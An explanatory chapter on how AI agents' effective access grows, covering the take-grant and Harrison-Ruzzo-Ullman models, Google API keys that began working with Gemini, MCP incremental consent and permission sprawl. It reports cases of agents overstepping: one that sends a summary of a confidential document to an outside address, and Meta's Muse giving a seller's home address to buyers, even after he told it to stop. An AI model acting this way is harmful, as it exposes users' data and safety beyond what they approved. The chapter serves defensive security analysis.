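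Other researchers have found the same structure in agents' tool calls. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent passes the permission check for every tool it uses. In the notation above, permission to read the document and permission to send messages outside form a minimal unsafe set. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) likewise treats the combination itself as the threat, without assuming a particular attacker.

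An office assistant may need both of those permissions, so withdrawing one isn't always practical. Jiang and colleagues instead attach a list of permitted destinations to every piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. This works only for data movements that their software can detect, and it depends on accurate descriptions of the tools.

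### When the permissions themselves can change

The closure calculation above used a fixed list of grants, but some principals can create accounts and grant permissions, so existing grants may lead to new ones. This can happen without anyone thinking of it as administration. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) points out that answering a coding agent's permission prompt may change the agent's policy. Older role-management systems separate the right to use a role from the right to assign it.

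Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether one can tell in advance if a principal could ever obtain a given right. They extended the access matrix with a finite list of commands that can change it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it runs a fixed series of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy principals or resources. For example, a command for sharing a file checks that the owner's cell contains "own", then adds "read" to a friend's cell.

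Harrison and his co-authors called a starting matrix unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could enter that right in a cell that did not already contain it. Almost any useful system is unsafe by this definition, since owners share files deliberately. Harrison and his co-authors therefore advised removing trusted principals from the matrix before asking whether it is safe, so that the answer covers only what everyone else could do.

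They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting matrix. They showed that an access matrix can simulate any *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of instructions. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

The matrix has one principal for each cell of the tape. Each principal owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A principal's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell, and the principal for the cell being read holds an extra right that records the machine's current state. Suppose the tape contains the symbols W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is reading the second cell in state *q*. Its instruction for this situation is to write Y, change to state *p* and move left. One command makes the corresponding changes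 to the matrix:

| Principal | Rights over itself before the move | Rights over itself after the move |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | W | W, *p* |
| *s*₂ | X, *q* | Y |
| *s*₃ | Y | Y |
| *s*₄ | Z, *end* | Z, *end* |

The command first checks that *s*₁ owns *s*₂ and that *s*₂ holds the rights X and *q*. The right *end* marks the last cell in use. When the machine moves past that cell, another command creates a new principal, so the tape can grow without limit.

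The matrix now goes through the same moves as the machine, so the right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide whether a right might appear could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Writing a separate algorithm for each protection system doesn't help, because Harrison and colleagues showed that for one particular system, no algorithm gives the correct answer for every starting matrix.

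The theorem rules out a checker that works for every system. An administrator may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared this to checking grammars for ambiguity. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people have proved that the grammars of many real programming languages are unambiguous.

The proof also depends on an unlimited supply of new principals, which no real organisation has. With a fixed number of principals and resources, the problem is decidable, because a program could in theory try every possible matrix. Harrison and colleagues showed that without commands that create anything, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*. In practice, this means every known general method can take exponentially longer as the system grows, so the answer may take too long to be useful.

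They found one easier case, in which every command performs a single operation. For any given system of this kind, an algorithm can decide safety in time polynomial in the size of the starting matrix. If the commands are also part of the input, the problem becomes NP-complete and is again probably hard. Tripunitara and Li later found that part of the original proof wrongly assumed that rights only accumulate in such systems, and they corrected it.

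Harrison and his co-authors did not consider the single-operation case very realistic. A single-operation command can't both create a file and make its creator the owner, which even a simple operating system needs to do.

### The take-grant model

No single method answers this question for every set of rules, but a particular set may be much easier to analyse. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) studied one such set, which became known as the take-grant model. They observed that simple protection operations can interact in extremely complex ways, and that informal arguments often overlook the details an attacker needs.

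Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, draws principals and resources as points in a graph. An arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first holds over the second. Only four kinds of change are possible:

- **Take.** If *x* has the "take" right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* holds.
- **Grant.** If *x* has the "grant" right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* holds.
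- **Create.** A principal can create a new point and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove.** A principal can delete rights that it holds over another point.

Suppose first that every point is a principal that can act. Then *p* can obtain a right over *q* exactly when some principal already holds that right and is connected to *p* by a chain of "take" or "grant" arrows, each pointing either way.

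A small example shows why. Backup agent B can read a payroll file and has the "take" right over reporting agent A. A has no rights over B, and B has no "grant" right over A, so it looks as though A can't get access to the file. But the two can arrange it in four steps:

1. A creates a shared folder and gives itself both the "take" and "grant" rights over it.
2. B takes the "grant" right over the folder from A.
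3. B grants the folder its own right to read the payroll file.
4. A takes that right from the folder.

A can now read the payroll file. In this model, if both agents cooperate, an arrow that seems to let rights flow only from A to B also lets them flow from B to A.

Passive resources such as files complicate the test because they can't start any of these steps, so a chain that passes through them must follow one of a few patterns of arrows. An algorithm can still answer the question in time proportional to the number of points and arrows. Letting principals create unlimited new points doesn't make the problem harder, because each new point is attached only to its creator and none of the four rules can join unconnected parts of the graph. In Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's model, by contrast, newly created principals serve as the unlimited tape.

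Snyder also asked when a principal can "steal" a right, meaning obtain it without any original owner granting it to anyone. Roughly, the thief must be able to obtain the "take" right over an owner. The owner may still help by accident, for instance by granting the thief some other useful right. Snyder also showed how to find the smallest number of principals that must act for a transfer to succeed. This number is useful to an administrator because a path that needs three trusted employees to cooperate is less worrying than one that a single agent can complete.

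The model is fast because it is simple, but it cannot express some conditions in real systems, such as a rule that an edit merges only if tests pass. A Purdue doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, added three extensions to the model and used it to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system. The thesis concluded that the extended model can find security flaws in real systems.

### What this means for real systems

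Modern access-control systems are finite and far more restricted than the 1976 model, but some are still hard to analyse. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied Next Generation Access Control, an American standard that grants access according to attributes such as a user's job or security clearance. They showed that deciding whether such a system is safe, meaning that no sequence of commands could create new access, is coNP-complete even when the numbers of users, resources and attributes are finite and each command performs a single operation.

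They also designed a faster algorithm. If *n* is the number of possible connections in the model, a simple search takes at least about 2ⁿ steps, whereas their algorithm never has to consider more than about 1.45ⁿ cases. For 50 connections, that is about 10¹⁵ steps compared with about 10⁸ cases. The algorithm is much faster still on some systems, but the common safeguard of making two attributes mutually exclusive pushes it close to its worst case. Organisations often use this safeguard so that, for example, the employee who prepares a pay cheque can't also authorise it.

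Exclusions of this kind make closure harder to compute. In the cooling plant, gaining a capability never removed another, so the program could keep adding to its set. With exclusive roles, an employee may have to give up one role to get another, and the outcome can depend on the order of the changes.

An organisation can still get a useful answer by ignoring these complications. It deletes every condition that requires a permission to be absent, ignores every step that removes a permission, and treats all the accounts an agent might create as one account with all their rights. The problem then becomes an ordinary closure calculation. If the forbidden capability doesn't appear in the result, no sequence of changes covered by the rules can produce it. If it does appear, it may be a false alarm, since the calculation might report that one employee can both prepare and authorise a pay cheque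 even though the actual rules prevent it. Miller made the same trade-off when he estimated effective access by following every arrow.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and, if it finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program will finish, which no algorithm can do in every case. With limits on the agent's memory and running time, the problem becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete.

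The proof requires an agent that can run the dangerous program. Permissions can be easier to analyse than behaviour, because a closure calculation considers everything the agent could do without predicting what it will choose. If G3 had never been approved, M could have run any program on its own machine, but a person would still have had to merge its edits before they could change the plant's temperature.

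## How a change elsewhere can widen an agent's access

An agent's effective access depends on its own permissions and on everything around them. Let *P* be the permissions in the agent's own record. Let *W* be the rest of the system: other principals' permissions, the connections between programs, what those programs do with the material they read, and the steps that people carry out by hand. Effective access is then a function of both:

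*E* = *f*(*P*, *W*)

A change in *W* can widen *E* while *P* stays exactly as it was. The reverse also happens, because an administrator can edit *P* without altering anything the agent can bring about. Both can happen to the reporting agent from the PassRole example:

| What happens | The agent's own record | Its effective access |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator lets the agent pass a role, but the agent can't create or alter any job that would use it. | Changes | Stays the same |
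| The administrator then lets the agent create jobs that use the role. | Changes | Grows |
| Another team sets up a program that runs any script the agent saves in a shared folder. | Stays the same | Grows |

G4, the cooling plant's deployment service, widened agent M's access in this last way. A reviewer comparing M's permissions at the end of May and the end of June would have found no difference.

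### Changes that widen access

At least five kinds of change can widen what an agent can do:

| Change | Example | Where it leaves a record |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a grant. | An agent that reads a calendar gets permission to edit it. | The agent's permissions |
| A new service accepts an old credential. | A language-model service accepts keys that developers created for maps. | The list of services that the key's owner has enabled |
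| Another system starts to act on what the agent writes. | A program begins to run scripts from a folder the agent can edit. | That program's settings |
| A human step disappears. | A repository starts to merge some edits automatically. | The repository's rules, or nowhere |
| A one-time approval becomes permanent. | A user answers a permission prompt with "always". | The user's approval settings |

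A review limited to an agent's permissions can miss other changes that widen its access, because only a new grant is sure to appear among those permissions. A human check can disappear without leaving a record anywhere, for instance when the person who merges the agent's edits gets busy and starts approving them unread.

### Google's API keys and Gemini

Google Cloud customers group their services into projects, and they create API keys so that Google knows which project to bill for a request. For more than ten years, Google told developers that these keys were not secrets. It instructed developers using Google Maps to paste a key into the code of a web page, where any visitor can read it. This advice was reasonable for a key that only identified a customer.

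Truffle Security, which makes software for finding exposed keys, reported in February 2026 that the advice had become dangerous. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (2026), Joe Leon explains that Google let developers use the same keys for Gemini, its family of language models. Once anyone enabled the Gemini service on a project, the project's existing keys could work with it, including keys on public web pages. Google showed no warning, asked for no confirmation and sent no email.

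A customer could restrict a key to particular services, but a new key was unrestricted by default. Let *S* be the set of enabled services in a project that accept API keys, and *R*(*k*) the set of services that the restrictions on key *k* allow. The key then works with

*S* ∩ *R*(*k*)

For an unrestricted key, *R*(*k*) contains every service, so the key works with all of *S*. Enabling another service therefore widens the access of every unrestricted key in the project, even though nobody has edited a key.

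Anyone who copied such a key from a web page could read files that the project's owner had stored through Gemini. They could also use up the project's quota or run up charges, which Leon thought could reach thousands of dollars a day.

Truffle Security looked for such keys in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of about 700 terabytes of public web pages. It found 2,863 live keys that also worked with Gemini. The researchers checked the keys by using them to request Gemini's list of available models (Willison, 2026). The keys' owners included large financial institutions, security companies, recruiting firms and Google itself.

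This test shows that Gemini accepted the keys, but not how many of the projects had stored anything private or how many strangers had used a key. The count also leaves out keys on pages that Common Crawl did not copy.

One of Google's own keys provides the clearest evidence that access grew after publication. Internet Archive copies show that the key had been on a public web page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. The page had no code for using an AI service. When Truffle Security tried the key, Gemini accepted it.

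Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google decided that the behaviour was intended. After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report from a customer issue to a bug on 2 December. It then began to block the exposed keys from Gemini, and in January it classified the problem as a privilege escalation, a way to gain more access than someone should have. Google had not finished fixing the underlying problem when the 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February.

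Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June 2026. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Google planned to reject all older keys by September and accept only "auth keys", which are backed by a service account and work only with Gemini by default. Under that plan, a Maps key can't become a Gemini credential just because a colleague enables a service.

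Truffle Security also cites developers' own accounts of large bills, including one for $82,000 within 48 hours of a key's theft and another for a million dollars.

Google advised customers to restrict their existing keys to Gemini. This works for a key that a program keeps private, but a published key with that restriction could still be used to access Gemini, so its owner needed to replace it. Customers could also struggle to find the right key. In *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer who had received Google's warning described going through every project in the organisation without working out which key it referred to.

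### Why the sequence matters

Leon argues that the sequence of events makes this a privilege escalation rather than a misconfiguration. This appears at first to conflict with the closure calculation, in which the order of the grants does not matter. A project with a public, unrestricted key and an active Gemini service is equally exposed whether the key or the service came first.

The order does affect what people could have known when they made their decisions. If Gemini is already active, a developer can find out before publishing a key that it gives access to private files. In the cases Leon describes, the developer published the key before it gave that access. The colleague who later enabled Gemini, perhaps for an internal prototype, had no obvious reason to think about a map on a web page.

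Enabling Gemini is also easier to reverse than publishing the key. An administrator can turn Gemini off again, but nobody can recall a key from everyone who has copied it. The developer took the irreversible step first, assuming the key would stay harmless.

An AI agent that held one of these keys would have gained access in the same way. For example, an AI travel agent that used a key to look up addresses could have read the project's Gemini files as soon as somebody enabled the service.

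Other permissions can widen in the same way if they cover a whole category and someone else decides what it includes. Permission to read a phone's notifications, for example, extends to apps the owner installs later. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters report, describes a Meta employee whose AI agent reminded her to answer a message on the encrypted messaging service Signal. She said she had not given the agent access to other apps. A colleague found that on Android phones the agent had permission to read notifications by default. Meta responded that the agent can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant.

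### "Allow Always" in Meta's Muse

The agent in that report was Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Whether Muse asks depends on what the user has already approved. SiliconANGLE describes a separate program, the Sentinel, that compares each action with existing policies and asks the user only if none of them authorises it.

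Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace sales and entered his home address as the pickup location. He chose Muse's "Allow Always" option over "Allow One Time", "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers later down the line", according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

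Muse then agreed on a price for a keyboard, sent the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup for that evening, all without Robb's knowledge. According to Robb's screenshots, cited in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, got the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27 and left at 9:38.

The permission setting seems to have worked as designed. *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, SMARTmania's Czech account of the case, explains that Robb had approved automatic replies from a template that contained the address. Meta found no breach of his privacy settings. Robb said the company promised to explain the permission more clearly.

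Robb seems to have thought of sending messages and accepting offers as separate actions, each with its own approval. On Marketplace, people agree to a sale by sending messages, so an agent allowed to send any reply can also accept an offer. "Allow Always" also covered replies to buyers who had not yet written, so Robb couldn't have read all the messages he was approving when he chose it.

Muse later sent Robb a different explanation, that it had wrongly treated two separate approvals, one for the pickup location and one for automatic replies, as permission to give buyers the address. If so, this would be another case of two harmless grants that were unsafe together. But a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may not match the cause, and NDTV Profit points out that neither the screenshots nor Robb's account independently explains the agent's decisions.

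Some of Muse's mistakes were unrelated to the "always" setting. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes another item for which Muse apparently suggested a price $100 below Robb's minimum, an error Meta acknowledged. Robb also told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. He said it gave the address to five of them. Telling an agent in a chat to behave differently leaves its permissions in place. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which did reduce its access.

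### Consent in small steps

Many programs get access to a user's data through OAuth. The user approves a list of *scopes*, labels such as `files:read` that each stand for certain permissions. With *incremental consent*, a program asks for a few scopes at the start and for more when a task requires them. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* recommends this as best practice.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the July 2026 version of the standard for connecting agents to tools, applies the same idea. Authorisation is optional in the standard. Where developers implement it, the program that connects the agent to a tool server should proceed as follows:

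1. It requests the scopes that the server asks for at the start. If the server doesn't specify any, the program requests everything on the server's published list, which should contain only the minimum for basic use.
2. If the agent later attempts something that its token doesn't cover, the server refuses and names the scopes required.
3. The program adds these scopes to the ones it requested before, and seeks approval for the combined set.
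4. It tries the original request again with the new token.

If *S*ₙ is the set of scopes after *n* rounds and *C*ₙ is the set that the server demands next, the program requests

*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ ∪ *C*ₙ

The small first set of scopes gives some protection, since an agent that only reads files never has to be given permission to delete them. According to Model Context Protocol's security guidance, someone who steals a token with broad scopes can use it on unrelated tools and data. Users also tend to decline a request with too many scopes.

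Later rounds can only add scopes, because a new token has to include the earlier ones or the agent may lose permissions it still needs. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that agents' tasks may run for a long time, span several systems and need more privileges along the way. But the procedure has no step that drops a scope once the agent has finished the work that needed it, and organisations have their own reasons for leaving unused grants in place.

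The set of scopes can also grow by more than the task requires. The security guidance recommends that a server ask for related scopes that commonly work together, to spare the user repeated interruptions. It also calls for programs to combine new scopes with those they previously requested, including any the user refused. The user or the authorisation server can refuse those scopes again.

Consent screens differ in how much of the accumulated access they show. An early draft on incremental consent from the IETF, the internet standards body, said that screens typically hide scopes the user has already granted, or at least mark them as approved. A user who sees only the latest addition is like a reviewer who judges each grant alone. The software vendor GMass complains in *oauth incremental authorization is useless* that Google's screen shows the earlier scopes again, which may scare users away.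 But repeating them gives users a better chance of noticing what the scopes allow together.

Even a complete list may cover only one server. The current specification requires each server to accept only tokens issued for it, but an agent can still use two servers in the same task. If one server lets the agent read confidential documents and another lets it send email, the user may approve each connection on a separate screen, and neither screen shows that the agent could now email those documents.

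Approval also stays in effect after the user gives it. *MCP* (2026), by the software vendor WorkOS, gives the example of an agent that asks to delete a production database using a scope its user approved three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the request goes ahead. WorkOS points out that the protocol gives the server no standard way to require confirmation that the user is still there.

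### Is this ordinary misconfiguration?

Part of the Google case was ordinary misconfiguration. A customer who had restricted a key to Maps was safe when a colleague enabled Gemini. The principle of least privilege already required that restriction, and Google's website displayed a warning about unauthorised use when someone created an unrestricted key. Restricting the key, and replacing it if it had become public, were also familiar remedies.

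Google made a mistake when it used one kind of key both as a public label and as a means of access to private data, and it eventually classified the problem as a bug in its own service. United Nations University's *Your Google Maps Key Might Now Be a Security Risk* goes too far when it attributes such risks to changed rules rather than to anyone's mistake.

But the term "misconfiguration" can mislead, because checking the settings when they were new would not always have revealed the dangerous access. In February 2023, a check could have found that Google's public key was unrestricted, but not that it gave access to Gemini, a service that did not yet exist. In other cases, no setting may be wrong. A program may run scripts from a shared folder exactly as its owners want, and an agent may have a good reason to write to that folder.

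An organisation can catch a setting that is wrong from the start by inspecting it once, but access can also widen later, when someone enables a service, connects two systems or removes an approval step. The organisation has to recheck what its existing agents and credentials can do each time someone makes such a change. Tools that compare access before and after a change are designed for this.

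## Why permissions accumulate

When someone enables a service or connects two systems, an agent's access widens only if the agent already holds a permission that applies to the new service or connection. The more unneeded permissions it holds, the more often such changes will widen its access.

Permission sprawl is the growth of this excess over time. Let *G*ₜ be what a principal holds at time *t*, and *N*ₜ what its work requires at that time. The excess is

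*X*ₜ = *G*ₜ \ *N*ₜ

An agent's excess permissions can grow either when somebody adds a permission that the work doesn't need or when the work changes while the permissions stay the same. Suppose an agent receives access to an old customer database in March to copy the records to a new one. The copying ends in April, but the agent still has access in May. Its excess permissions have grown even though nobody has edited them.

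Sprawl differs from granting too much at the outset, where the excess exists from the first day. It also differs from misconfiguration, where a setting isn't what its owner intended, such as when someone accidentally makes a folder public. An organisation can avoid both mistakes and still end up with sprawl, because a permission that was right in March may be unnecessary by May. To prevent sprawl, somebody has to keep removing access that is no longer needed.

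### Refusals get noticed and excess access doesn't

When a system refuses a legitimate request, work stops. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) points out that users tell administrators about refused requests but rarely notice or complain about excessive permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the quick complaints as an advantage of refusing access by default, but those complaints also pressure administrators to grant access quickly, and nobody presses them to grant it narrowly.

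Xu and colleagues' *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined cases from online forums and mailing lists. According to a later account by Shen and her co-authors, 38.1% of the fixes also allowed access that they shouldn't have. Many of these mistakes came from trial and error. The software gives too little information to show which setting blocked a request, so administrators loosen one setting after another until the request succeeds. People who ask for help on a forum are already stuck, so the rate for routine fixes may be lower.

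The advice people receive can make things worse. In one case, an Apache web server refused a request, and the forum answer with the most votes was to turn off the server's access control completely.

Shen and colleagues tested whether better information would help by asking 11 professionals and 9 graduate students to fix five access problems based on real cases. For half of the attempts, participants had a report that listed possible fixes and showed what else each one would allow. A security expert judged 44% of the fixes made without the report insecure, compared with 2% of those made with it. In one problem, a student volunteer couldn't open this year's university applications. Four of the ten participants without the report added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group. This appeared to solve the problem because the volunteer could then open the applications, but the group could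 also read financial records.

*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (2023), by the same researchers, examined the log messages of five widely used server programs. Depending on the program, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places in the code that refuse access logged nothing under the default settings. In an experiment with 32 administrators and six problems, more informative messages reduced the number of insecure fixes from 27 to 1.

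Both experiments were small, and in each the researchers were testing their own tool. The results still give good reason to think that many excessive grants come from a lack of information rather than carelessness. Information doesn't always prevent them, though. Three participants in the *Multiview* experiment had a log message that described the missing permission, but they searched for the message online and copied a command that opened the folders to every user of the machine.

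These studies predate the wide use of AI agents, but agents' requests for permission create a similar pressure. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This shows that a prompt rarely stops an agent from getting more access, though not how many prompts users should have refused.

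The people who could redesign the permissions may not hear about the refusals. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people in a multinational company, reports that such problems and their consequences often remain invisible to the people who make security decisions. The administrator who receives the complaint has to handle it with the existing roles.

### Broad roles and expanding tasks

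An administrator who knows exactly what access someone needs may still grant more, because assigning a ready-made role is quicker than writing and testing a precise one. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with the data-security company Cyera, found that organisations intentionally give workers broad access to avoid delaying their work.

Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, which summarises the study, reports that organisations manage more than 80% of access to online business software through broad, fixed profiles, and that in some environments nearly 30% of users have administrator privileges. The article also gives the 80% figure for Salesforce, a widely used customer-records system, so the figure may describe Salesforce alone. Salesforce advises against using profiles this way. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions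 Go Unused* reports that the Salesforce systems it examined were worse than the average for all business software.

Agents make precise roles harder to write because their tasks vary. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding agent that connects to GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, with an older type of access token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the next task might be to repair a program, which requires permission to edit code. The one after that might involve another repository.

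If the agent has *k* tasks that need the permission sets *N*₁ to *N*ₖ, a role that covers all of them must contain

*N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₖ

Suppose an agent has ten tasks, and each needs two permissions that all the tasks share and three of its own. A role that covers all ten tasks contains 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 permissions, and 27 of them are unused during any one task. Every permission is justified, because removing it would prevent some of the work. Granting access separately for each task would reduce the excess but require more approvals.

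An agent's list of tasks also grows. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job requires only read access. The team then asks the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires permission to make changes. Instead of designing a new role, the team grants a broader one than it intended and moves on. Other teams give an agent an administrator role to get a trial working. Once the trial works, they have no pressing reason to reduce the agent's permissions, and doing so might stop the agent working.

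### Why access remains after the work ends

People ask for access when they need it, but usually nobody needs an old permission removed. Security Buzz notes that organisations rarely revoke permissions they granted to get a project moving or fix a problem. Microsoft says that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

Removal is even less likely if the agent has no owner. The employee who built it may change jobs or leave, while the agent keeps its credentials and connections. Tal Baron is the chief executive of Arrakis Security, which sells security for AI agents. In Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, he says that when an agent falls out of use, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

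An administrator who considers removing a permission often can't tell what would stop working. EDUCAUSE Review's *Reclaiming the Keys to the Kingdom* found that universities commonly gave staff unnecessary administrator rights on their computers and that people resisted losing them. Some had good reasons. Certain researchers used old software that wouldn't run without those rights, and others travelled far from anyone who could help them.

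Let *p* be the chance that someone still needs a permission and *c* the cost of interrupting their work. Let *q* be the chance that leaving the permission in place contributes to an incident, and *h* the harm that would result. The organisation should remove the permission if

*qh* > *pc*

Suppose removing a permission has a 5% chance of interrupting work, which would cost £2,000, and keeping it has a 0.1% chance of contributing to a £1 million loss. The expected cost is £100 for removing it and £1,000 for keeping it, so removal is better for the organisation. But an administrator who removes it has a 5% chance of causing an obvious failure tomorrow. If the administrator keeps it, the chance of an incident is only 0.1%, the incident might happen years later, and investigators may never connect it to this decision.

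Many organisations try to counter this with access reviews, in which a manager periodically goes through a list of permissions and confirms or revokes each one. In interviews for *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) found difficulties with the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. A reviewer had to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the policy.

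Jaferian and his co-authors designed a new display for reviewers and compared it with two commercial products in a test with 340 participants. The new display made reviews more efficient in five of seven scenarios. Accuracy improved in one task and got worse in another, probably because a clearer list saves time but can't supply missing knowledge about what a job requires. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), Michael Scott, the head of information security at the data-access software company Immuta, describes a similar gap. He says that he can assess risks and set controls, but that data owners often know better whether a particular task should use their data.

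Reviews that miss some unneeded permissions can still limit the excess. Suppose ten permissions become unnecessary every quarter, and a review at the end of the quarter removes a share *r* of all the unnecessary ones. The number left after each review eventually settles at

10(1 − *r*) / *r*

If each review removes half of them, ten remain. If it removes a fifth, forty remain. Without any removals, the number keeps growing.

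### How much access goes unused

Several companies and researchers have measured excess access, mostly before organisations began to use many agents. Two of the earlier results, both cited by Parkinson and colleagues, come from Koishybayev and colleagues' 2022 academic study of GitHub workflows (automated jobs that test or publish code) and Microsoft's 2023 analysis of accounts on several cloud platforms. StrongDM's *Mastering Least Privilege* (2024) includes a count of credentials that give more than ordinary access.

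| Who counted | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koishybayev and colleagues, 2022 | 447,000 GitHub workflows | 99.8% of workflows had more access than they needed |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Accounts on several cloud platforms | Accounts used 1% of their permissions |
| StrongDM, 2024 | 225 companies | 85% of credentials with elevated privileges went unused for 90 days |
| Oso and Cyera, 2026 | 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions | Workers used 4% of their permissions in 90 days |

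The percentages measure different things. The GitHub figure is a share of workflows, and a small excess counts as much as a large one. StrongDM counted credentials, while Microsoft, Oso and Cyera counted permissions. All the companies in the table sell products for controlling access or protecting data, so they benefit if customers find the results alarming. The results may still be right, but this is a reason to look closely at how the companies describe them.

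Microsoft's 2023 count contradicts the claim in Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that in fifty years nobody had bothered to measure least privilege. The Oso and Cyera study does have a very large sample, in which workers have an average of 1,500 permissions each. The companies announced it in Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) as a warning against giving agents the permissions employees already have.

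The study's best-known figure, that 96% of permissions go unused, combines active and inactive users. Security Buzz reports that users who were active at all during the 90 days used 17% of their permissions. If both percentages come from the same total, active users held only about 24% of the permissions (4 ÷ 17), and inactive users held the other three-quarters. An organisation with this pattern could remove a lot of access by closing unused accounts, without working out which permissions each active employee needs.

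The study also found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive data available to them and that 31% of workers could change or delete such data. Oso concludes that workers have ten times the access they need, counting any data that a worker didn't open within 90 days as unnecessary.

None of these figures comes from tracking the same people or programs over several years. They show that excess access is common, but not how much of it accumulated and how much was there from the start. The GitHub result, for instance, could be due entirely to initial settings that granted too much access.

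### Agents that nobody uses

Arrakis Security's *2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report* examined thousands of agents in the working systems of the company's customers over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in the previous 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in 180 days.

The 60-day figure probably overstates the problem. Help Net Security points out that some agents run only quarterly, and these can easily be idle for 60 days. They wouldn't normally be idle for 180 days, so the 44% figure is better evidence that organisations have abandoned agents without removing their access.

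Someone may still be able to start a dormant agent, which would then have the access that its stored credentials and connections provide. Many agents have a *webhook*, a web address that starts a program when it receives a request. If the webhook doesn't require a signature, the agent can't verify who sent the request, and in some cases anyone who knows the address can start it. Arrakis found that outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook. Across all the agents, active and dormant, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger.

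Those credentials may be old. Nineteen percent of the agents used never-expiring keys or tokens stored in their own settings. Eighty-two percent had at least one of the problems Arrakis looked for, and about 38% had two or more. Arrakis's customers may not be typical of organisations that use agents, and the company sells protection against the problems it counted.

### What the unused share misses

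The usual measure of excess access compares the permissions a principal used during some period, *U*, with those it was entitled to use, *G*:

unused share = 1 − |*U*| / |*G*|

The share of permissions that go unused depends on what counts as one permission. Oso gives the example of a sales operations manager with eight types of permission, such as viewing, editing and deleting sales opportunities. Over 90 days she used two of the eight, so 75% were unused. The system contained 500 opportunities, of which she viewed 15 and edited 3. If each operation on each opportunity counts separately, she used 18 of the 1,000 permissions to view or edit them, and 98.2% were unused, although her access was the same. It would be hard to limit her access to only the opportunities she opened, since she may not have known in advance which ones they would be.

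The unused share also says little about what a principal can do. Here agent M from the cooling plant appears with two other invented principals:

| Principal | Permissions held | Used in 90 days | Unused share | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk agent | 50 | 2 | 96% | Read 50 public manuals |
| Agent M | 2 | 2 | 0% | Change the plant's temperature through the deployment service |
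| Emergency account | 10 | 0 | 100% | Shut down the plant in a fire |

Agent M regularly uses both its permissions, to read measurements and to propose edits, so an administrator who ranked these principals by the share of their permissions they don't use would put M last. But M is dangerous because one of those permissions begins a control path that gives it control nobody meant it to have.

The emergency account would be first on the list, but removing its permissions could be a serious mistake. If emergencies occur at random about once every two years, a review of the previous 90 days would find the account unused about 88% of the time. An administrator can use the unused share to decide which permissions to investigate, but not to decide which to remove.

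### Are agents a different problem?

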